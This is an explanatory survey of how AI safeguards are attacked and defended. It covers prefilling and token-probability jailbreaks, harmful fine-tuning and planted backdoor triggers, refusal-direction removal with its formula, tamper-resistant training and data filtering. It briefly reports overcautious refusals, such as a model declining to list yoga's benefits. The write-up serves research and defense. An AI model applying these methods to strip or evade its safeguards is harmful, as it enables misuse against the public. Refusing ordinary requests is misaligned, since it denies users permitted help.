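Current models differ widely in how well they resist prefilling. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to three models through their providers' APIs. Without prefilling, the models refused almost all of them. With a fixed, agreeable opening, Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave harmful answers to 78%, DeepSeek V4 Flash to 19% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1%. With an opening that restated the particular request, the rates rose to 83% for Gemini and 56% for DeepSeek, and stayed at 1% for Claude.

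Google's API filters are off by default for Gemini 3, so Gemini's result mostly reflects the model's own training. The requests come from AdvBench, a public 2023 collection that Andriushchenko and colleagues also used. Developers have had years to train their models on requests like these, which makes Gemini's result more surprising and Claude's a little less impressive. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a model can accept a prefilled answer and still refuse the request.

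Several providers have removed the feature instead. OpenAI's main endpoints (the addresses that customers' software sends requests to) ignore any answer the customer has started. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, according to its *Release notes*, and released Claude Opus 4.6 without prefilling a month later. Its later models also reject requests with prefilled answers, though Haiku 4.5 continued to accept them. DeepSeek's API, however, accepts prefilled answers and even prefilled reasoning.

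Brůna and colleagues found that Google's native endpoint no longer accepted prefilled answers for Gemini 3, but that a second endpoint, built for compatibility with software written for OpenAI's API, still did. They used the second endpoint for their attack and reported the problem to the affected providers in May 2026. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report that every Gemini model they tested accepted prefilling as of July. The findings may differ because the two papers used different endpoints. Removing prefilling from one endpoint does little to prevent attacks if another still offers it.

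Prefilling has many harmless uses. In an earlier customer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic recommended it to make Claude return data in a fixed format, skip introductory remarks and stay in character during role-play. Prefilling a single opening bracket was enough to make Claude produce structured data that other software could read.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the company removed prefilling because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of it unnecessary. It doesn't mention jailbreaks as a reason. Customers now have to use a separate feature for structured output, or ask for the format they want and delete any introduction the model still adds. If a reply breaks off, they must send the unfinished text back in a new message or start again. Most customers can probably make these changes with a few hours of reprogramming.

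One use that Anthropic lists, getting around unnecessary refusals, is harder to replace safely because the same mechanism also gets around refusals of harmful requests. Anthropic's answer is that newer models refuse more appropriately. Safety researchers also lose a tool, since *Spilling the Beans* used prefilled answers to try to draw hidden objectives out of Claude Sonnet 4. Customers can still write the model's earlier replies in a conversation, but that gives them less influence than writing the start of the current one.

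### Token probabilities

Token probabilities show how close a model came to complying, so an attacker who can see them can build on small gains. Suppose the chance that a model opens its reply with an agreeable word is one in a million. A change of wording that triples the chance still produces a refusal almost every time, so an attacker who sees only text would probably discard it. An attacker who sees the probability can keep the change and try another. After eleven changes that each triple the chance, it is about 18%.

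Andriushchenko and colleagues used this principle against OpenAI's models in 2024. Their program added a string of text to a harmful request, changed part of it at random, and kept each change that made the model more likely to begin its reply agreeably. To shorten the search, the program could start from a string that had already worked on an easier request. On GPT-4 Turbo, their jailbreak prompt succeeded on 28% of requests by itself and 96% with the search.

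This is a weaker test of access than the one for prefilling. The search also gave the attackers many more attempts, and Andriushchenko and colleagues don't report how a blind search of the same length would have done. The scores also helped little without a good starting prompt. Against GPT-4o, their standard prompt never worked, and adding the search barely helped. A prompt rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and the search raised this to 100%.

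Providers can limit what token probabilities reveal without withholding them entirely. OpenAI's API returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but attackers could often word the prompt so that the token they needed appeared among them. Two earlier attacks had relied on a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported probabilities, and both attacks stopped working. Customers lost very little, because they could still use the setting to steer the model's wording.

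Random variation in the scores also hinders an attacker. When the team sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times with sampling randomness turned off, the reported probabilities still varied. This variation can hide a small improvement. The search still succeeded, but less efficiently.

Anthropic didn't provide token probabilities for its Claude models, so attackers couldn't search on them directly. They could still search on GPT-4 and try the resulting strings on Claude. These strings worked on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus.

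Withholding token probabilities makes a model less useful to ordinary customers. A company that uses a model to sort insurance claims, for instance, can use the probabilities to find uncertain cases and pass them to a person. Without them, it has to ask the model how confident it is, or run the same claim several times and see whether the answers agree. Researchers who study how models make predictions lose more, because estimating a small probability by repeated sampling is slow.

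Letting users control the randomness of sampling creates a related risk. Qi and colleagues point out that when refusals depend on the first few words of a reply, sampling many replies under varied settings will sometimes produce a different opening that leads to a harmful answer. Several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, reject requests that change these settings. This removes one way of producing unusual openings, but customers can no longer use the settings to make output more varied or more predictable.

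### Fine-tuning through an API

Customers fine-tune models for particular kinds of work. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) mentions a version of GPT-4o that reached a record score on a software engineering test after training on experts' solutions. Companies also train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, or teach a model to follow the company's own format. The customer uploads pairs of requests and ideal replies, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them.

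Fine-tuning on very few examples can undo refusal training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then tested it on 330 other harmful requests across 11 categories. The share of replies to which GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

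| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| 10 examples of obedience, with no harmful content | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, another general set | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the team used both before and after training. OpenAI ran the training and let customers choose only the number of passes through the data, so the attackers needed no other control over the process. The last two rows show that a customer with no bad intentions can also weaken a model's refusals, though much less.

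The shallowness of refusal training helps explain why so little data is enough. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log π(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>)

which is large when the model gives the tokens of the desired answer a low probability. In a harmful answer, the least likely tokens for a refusal-trained model are the first few, so they produce the largest corrections. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and tested it along the way. Its rate of harmful answers was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They found that limiting how far training can shift the first few tokens reduces the damage. A provider could build such a limit into its fine-tuning service.

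Harmful fine-tuning is more powerful when combined with a jailbreak prompt. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) put jailbreak prompts into the harmful training examples and then used the same kind of prompt on the finished model. On GPT-4, this did more damage than ordinary harmful fine-tuning, even when the ordinarily tuned model was also given a jailbreak prompt. The most severe version scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a reply helps with a harmful request. Three published prompt-only jailbreaks were much less severe. The tuned model behaved almost normally without the jailbreak prompt, so the prompt also acted as a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behavior.

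### Countermeasures for fine-tuning and their costs

Providers mainly defend their fine-tuning APIs by running classifiers on the training data and rejecting datasets with too much flagged content. Allowing a little flagged content avoids rejecting customers whose data sets off the classifier by accident. But ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so the permitted amount has to be very small.

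Early checks on fine-tuning data were weak. Qi and colleagues tested 100 harmful training examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the check OpenAI was using on fine-tuning data at the time blocked none of the examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100, which suggests that a provider willing to pay for a stronger checker could catch openly harmful data. But neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged the ten examples of obedience.

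*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) argues that an attacker can evade any defense that checks training examples individually. The attacker uses examples that look harmless separately but together teach the model something harmful. To catch this, a provider would have to consider the dataset as a whole or test the fine-tuned model. The paper concedes that its own attack isn't the most practical one available, so it is more a warning to providers than an immediate threat.

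Data checks also require the provider to inspect material that customers may consider confidential, such as medical correspondence or unpublished code. A strict classifier will sometimes reject legitimate work too. For example, a company that trains a model to recognize threats or fraud has to show it examples of them.

A provider can instead mix its own examples of refusals into every customer's data. In the 2023 experiments, adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut the rate of harmful replies from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 10 refusals to the 10 examples of obedience cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. With Alpaca, adding 1,000 refusals lowered it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Even the reduced rates were well above those of the original model. Customers also get a model trained partly on data they didn't choose, and the experiments didn't measure how much this reduces its usefulness for their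 tasks.

Testing the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it catches damage from any source, including harmless data. But it delays every customer and can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful replies to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% with it. The provider's classifiers can still screen what such a model writes once it is in use. The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo don't show how well the same methods would have worked against the stronger classifiers of 2026.

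The surest way to prevent fine-tuning attacks is not to offer fine-tuning, and Anthropic's API did not offer it in late 2025. Customers who need a specialized model then have to use longer prompts, which cost more to run, or go elsewhere. Some will choose an open-weight model, whose developer can't check their training data or the resulting model.

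## How safeguards are removed from open-weight models, and attempts to prevent it

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't block prefilling or fine-tuning, as an API provider can, because anyone who downloads the model can do both on their own machines. Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the download, and it is stored in the weights, which an attacker can change.

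### What possession of the weights adds

Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can monitor how they use it, ban them or limit how often they try. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused when AISI tested its hacking skills, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the tasks a few times. If they had done this through a guarded API, the provider might have closed their account.

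Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, costs about $46 with the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest open-weight models need data-center hardware, but an attacker can rent it. The rental company normally sees that a customer is running a program, but not what the model writes.

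An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in any weight, or in any part of the input, would affect the probability of a chosen output. An attacker who sees only token probabilities has to test each change of wording, whereas gradients estimate the effects of many changes in one calculation. Some prompts found using gradients also work on closed models.

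The attacker can also read and alter the model's internal activity, which makes it possible to remove refusals with comparatively few resources. According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model.

### Fine-tuning on the attacker's own machine

An attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model shifts its weights toward complying with harmful requests, just as with fine-tuning through an API. The model usually learned what it knows about subjects like chemistry and hacking in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, so fine-tuning only has to change whether it answers, which takes little data. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama 2's refusals with 100 examples and six weight updates.

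When an attacker fine-tunes a model on their own machine, no provider inspects the training examples, adds refusals to them or tests the result. The attacker can choose how strongly to train, check the model after every few updates and start again from the original model if something goes wrong. To save memory, they can leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones.

*Illusory Safety* (2025), a study by FAR.AI, applied harmful fine-tuning to a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from DeepSeek and to three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four were vulnerable. A few months earlier, the researchers had found that larger and more capable models could be even more vulnerable to some of these attacks. The closed models' advantage against this attack was that their providers could still improve the checks or withdraw the service.

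An attacker who fine-tunes a model needs examples of harmful answers, and training a large model takes considerably more computing power than running it. Careless training can also damage the model's other abilities. In 2024, researchers found a way to remove safeguards without training.

### The refusal direction

As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads this list and adds to its values. The list defines an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space, so an arrow would extend further in a certain direction when, for example, the text is about a certain topic.

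Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that represents refusal. They gave each of 13 open-weight chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the internal activity just before the model began its reply. They then subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = (average activity on harmful prompts) − (average activity on harmless prompts)

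The team calculated this difference at many points in the model and kept the one that controlled refusals best while changing other behavior least. Dividing *r* by its length gives *r̂*, an arrow of length 1 in the same direction. To remove that direction from any internal state *x*, they subtracted the part of *x* that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *x*)

The dot product *r̂* · *x* measures how far *x* extends in the refusal direction. After the subtraction, it is always zero.

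As a made-up example with two dimensions, suppose the average internal state is (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8). Take a new harmful request with the internal state (4, 7). Its dot product with *r̂* is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, so the subtraction removes 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6). A harmless request at (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 and ends up at (0.8, −0.6). Before the subtraction, the model could distinguish the requests by their scores of 8 and 2 in the refusal direction. Afterwards, both score zero, but they still differ in the other dimension, which might represent their subject. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions remain, which may be why the operation does so little damage to its other abilities.

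Arditi and colleagues also added *r* to a model's internal activity, which made it refuse harmless requests too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a version of Google's Gemma replied that the information could be dangerous. Since removing the direction suppresses refusals and adding it produces them, the direction appears to help cause refusals. The team also found that a well-known type of jailbreak, in which software searches for text to add to the prompt, works partly by suppressing this direction.

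An attacker can make an equivalent change to the weights once instead of repeating the subtraction every time the model runs. No layer can then write anything in the refusal direction. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can copy. The table shows how often the edited models complied with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test.

| Model | Original model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
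|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edited Llama 2 models still refused most requests when given the default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. But whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt, so the last column better reflects what an attacker would get. On the Qwen models, the edit worked about as well as an attack that used gradients to find a separate prompt for each request. Arditi and colleagues report that the edit had minimal effects on the models' other capabilities.

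### Challenges to the single direction

Later research suggests that refusal is more complicated than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, although those for safety refusals were relatively similar. When the researchers removed directions, some components of refusal remained. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarizes two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, so it may still register a request as harmful while answering it.

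These findings qualify the explanation of why the attack works more than the claim that it works. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can still get it from a model that declines unclear questions.

### Safeguards that were weak on release

An open-weight model may help with harmful requests because somebody removed its safeguards or because they were weak to begin with. The developer could have fixed only the second problem with ordinary refusal training.

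DeepSeek-V4-Pro had weak safeguards on release. In FAR.AI's test of May 2026, the model blocked every harmful request sent without a jailbreak, but three attacks each succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. A public jailbreak written for an earlier model took about 15 minutes and worked every time. An attack that claimed special authorization took 45 minutes to develop, and one that prefilled a fake safety check took 150 minutes. Each of these two succeeded on 99.6% of requests. According to *Security Stress Test*, the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The testers used DeepSeek's official API and did not modify the weights, so any safeguards on the company's servers failed as well.

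The results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, depend on how testers worded their requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result when it ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for known software flaws without saying that the purpose was malicious.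 GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal, so an attacker can avoid refusals by describing the work as a security engineer would.

CAISI tested the closed models with their classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, as Artificial Analysis's index does. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because it didn't test a version with the refusals removed.

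Other open-weight models refuse harmful requests well as released. In tests by the cloud company Ubicloud, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about 98 out of 100 for refusing such requests, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 98.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 84, but all four models scored above 93 for resisting jailbreaks. FAR.AI had near-perfect success against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the results probably differ because Ubicloud used older attacks from public benchmarks. High scores on such tests show that a developer trained its model to refuse familiar requests, but they are weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks chosen for it.

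Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 6% and 22% of the time, least often against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Microsoft's Phi-4. When the attack continued over several turns, success rates ranged from 26% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 93% for Mistral Large 2. Mistral acknowledged that Large 2 had no moderation mechanisms. Gemma 3 1B is very small, which may have made it less able to follow a long manipulative conversation.

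The later Cisco study of 15 closed models found multi-turn rates of 8% to 88%, a range that overlaps heavily with this one. An open model whose weights haven't been edited isn't necessarily much easier to jailbreak than a closed one. The developer's effort on safety training probably matters more. But once an attacker changes the weights, a good score on such a test offers little assurance.

### Models with their safeguards removed

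GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, shows how quickly this can happen. The company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai initially gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

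By early September, a startup was selling a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, calls the method "orthogonalization", Arditi and colleagues' name for their edit to the weights. The company markets the model for offensive cyber work and testing other systems, apparently to developers who find the safeguards of models like Claude Fable 5 too cautious. The company says the edited model keeps the original's reasoning and coding ability, and still won't produce text about self-harm or the sexual abuse of children.

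In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the conclusion, though CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 helped with exploits without refusing.

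Most attackers wouldn't have to spend the $1,200, because other people share their edited models. In July 2026, the platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a popular term for models whose refusal direction has been removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive cyber work, but similar models stayed up. The creator of another edited GLM-5.3 says that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, so these edits don't always remove refusals as completely as Anthropic's did.

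Removing such models from the largest platform would at least make them harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but says this is different from offering the result to everyone. People also use these models for legitimate work. A security tester may need a model that writes exploits on request, and a researcher may want to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

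### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive changes to the weights. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR). During training, this method repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have been less effective. The aim is to make the harmful ability hard to recover through further training. The researchers reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

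Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and a related defense in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes to the fine-tuning settings defeated the defenses, and in some cases changing the random seed was enough. These defenses train the model against a sample of possible attacks, but an attacker with the weights can try any number of others and needs only one to work. To show that such a model is safe, a developer would have to anticipate settings that nobody has tried.

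Refusal training remains the usual safeguard for released models, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. Chang and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps against malicious fine-tuning in their technical documents, while the documents from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't mention safety or security.

Some developers also publish classifiers to run alongside open models. In the summer of 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital that runs an open-weight chatbot could use it to stop patients from misusing the service, but an attacker running their own copy of the model would leave it out.

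### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing the refusals reveals little. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions testing knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but no worse on unrelated subjects.

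The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 3,000 books. The attack on Llama 2's refusals needed only 100 examples. This difference makes sense because a filtered model has to be taught the knowledge that a model trained to refuse already has. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defenses applied after pretraining.

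Filtering has limits, however. The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker could connect such a model to a search tool or give it papers to read. Someone with enough text, computing power and patience could presumably train the knowledge back in. Developers also have to filter before pretraining, so they can't protect an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

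Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. Much of the knowledge needed to exploit a program is also needed to write or repair one, so removing it would make the model worse at programming, one of the main uses of these models. The experiments also used small models, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that the filter leaves in.

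### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would fine-tune its gpt-oss models, so before releasing them in August 2025 it fine-tuned them itself to find out how dangerous they could become. Wallace and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The team trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. It also trained the model to solve hacking challenges using software tools.

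Even after this training, the model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially exceed what they could already do. OpenAI cites these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

This kind of test checks whether a model would be acceptable without its safeguards, which an ordinary test of refusals can't show. It doesn't stop anyone from removing the safeguards, but it is a sensible check before an irreversible release. Its value depends on how well the developer imitates future attackers, who may have better training methods and tools a year later, and on whether the developer is willing to hold back a model that fails. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next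 Web.

### How far open models lag behind

Removing a model's refusals matters little if the model can't do anything dangerous, so the danger depends on how close open models are to the best closed ones. AISI measures this gap by finding the closed model that a new open model matches in performance and counting the months between their releases.

AISI used two types of test. One consists of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. The other simulates attacks on whole networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the network simulation, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts GLM-5.2's lag at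 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate could be off in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and it considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The gap also differs by subject. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models across five fields, although DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months.

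AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In August, about four months later, GLM-5.3 came close on two of Anthropic's tests, according to Vonk. It built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On another set of 100 programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of 4%, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.2 none.

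Other tests were less alarming. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading closed ones. In July 2026, the US and UK institutes tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 exploit tasks. It never ran code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* interprets Kimi K3's result as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. GLM-5.3's later results weaken that argument, at least for cyberattacks.

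Real attacks provide less evidence. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But attackers rarely announce which model they used, and Z.ai has no logs from downloaded copies. Serious attacks may also take more than a month to prepare or discover.

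### The case for releasing weights

Supporters of open weights argue that the risks should be weighed against the benefits. AISI, despite its warnings, lists several. An organization can run an open model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from concentrating power.

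Outsiders can also study open models in ways that an API doesn't allow. Arditi and colleagues could discover the refusal direction only because they could read and edit the models' internal activity, and *Deep Ignorance* needed full control over the models it tested. The same access lets outsiders strengthen a model's safeguards with further training and publish the result. Companies that want a safer product can adopt the improved version, but attackers won't, so this work helps well-meaning users much more than it prevents deliberate misuse.

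Defenders can use capable open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, in its defense. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster than the organizations they target. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware group can. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has far more technical staff than most hospitals.

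The remaining disagreement is partly about what anyone can still prevent. A July 2026 article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing their own systems and private ones. But even a temporary lead for closed models helps with that work. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI estimates that defenders have 4 to 7 months to fix the vulnerabilities such a model finds before people can download one with similar skills and remove its refusals.

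## Whether reasoning before answering makes a model harder to jailbreak

Refusal training mostly shapes the first few words of a reply. A reasoning model writes a long trace before those words, which gives it more opportunity to identify a request as harmful, but also to produce reasoning that leads it to help. Both effects can occur even when the attacker sees only the final answer.

### Deliberative alignment

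OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to apply them in its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI blamed earlier safety failures partly on models having to answer instantly and infer the rules from labeled examples.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant policy in the system prompt and has a model reason about and answer safety-related requests. A second model that also has the policy filters the results.
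3. It deletes the policy from these examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that the model learns to recall the policy from memory.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with the second model scoring the answers against the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks its o1 model for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website. The request is in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, and the user tells o1 not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the request, cites the rule against helping people break the law, identifies the encoding as a trick and refuses.

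OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. A model that simply refused more often would have improved only at resisting jailbreaks. But o1 had also learned OpenAI's safety policies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the test's jailbreaks were designed for models without this training, and that new ones would probably target o1's reasoning.

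### More computation at answering time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI better isolated the effect of reasoning. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying only how much the models reasoned, and didn't train them against the attacks.

Most of the tests had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Some attacks filled the block with many examples of the wrong behavior, while others used a language model that revised its attack up to 25 times. Stronger attacks worked more often, but at any given strength, the success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. Instructions planted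 in web pages also mostly stopped working with longer reasoning.

The team then tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests. It scored each model on the worst tenth of its replies to each request, to simulate an attacker who knows the three or four best jailbreaks for that request. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 working prompts for each level, then tried each one at the other four levels.

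| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the number of attempts testers needed, from 11 to about 23. That gain is modest compared with that of Anthropic's classifiers, which cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts about twentyfold in the company's own tests. The three middle levels hardly differ, and with only 20 successes per level, some of the variation is probably chance.

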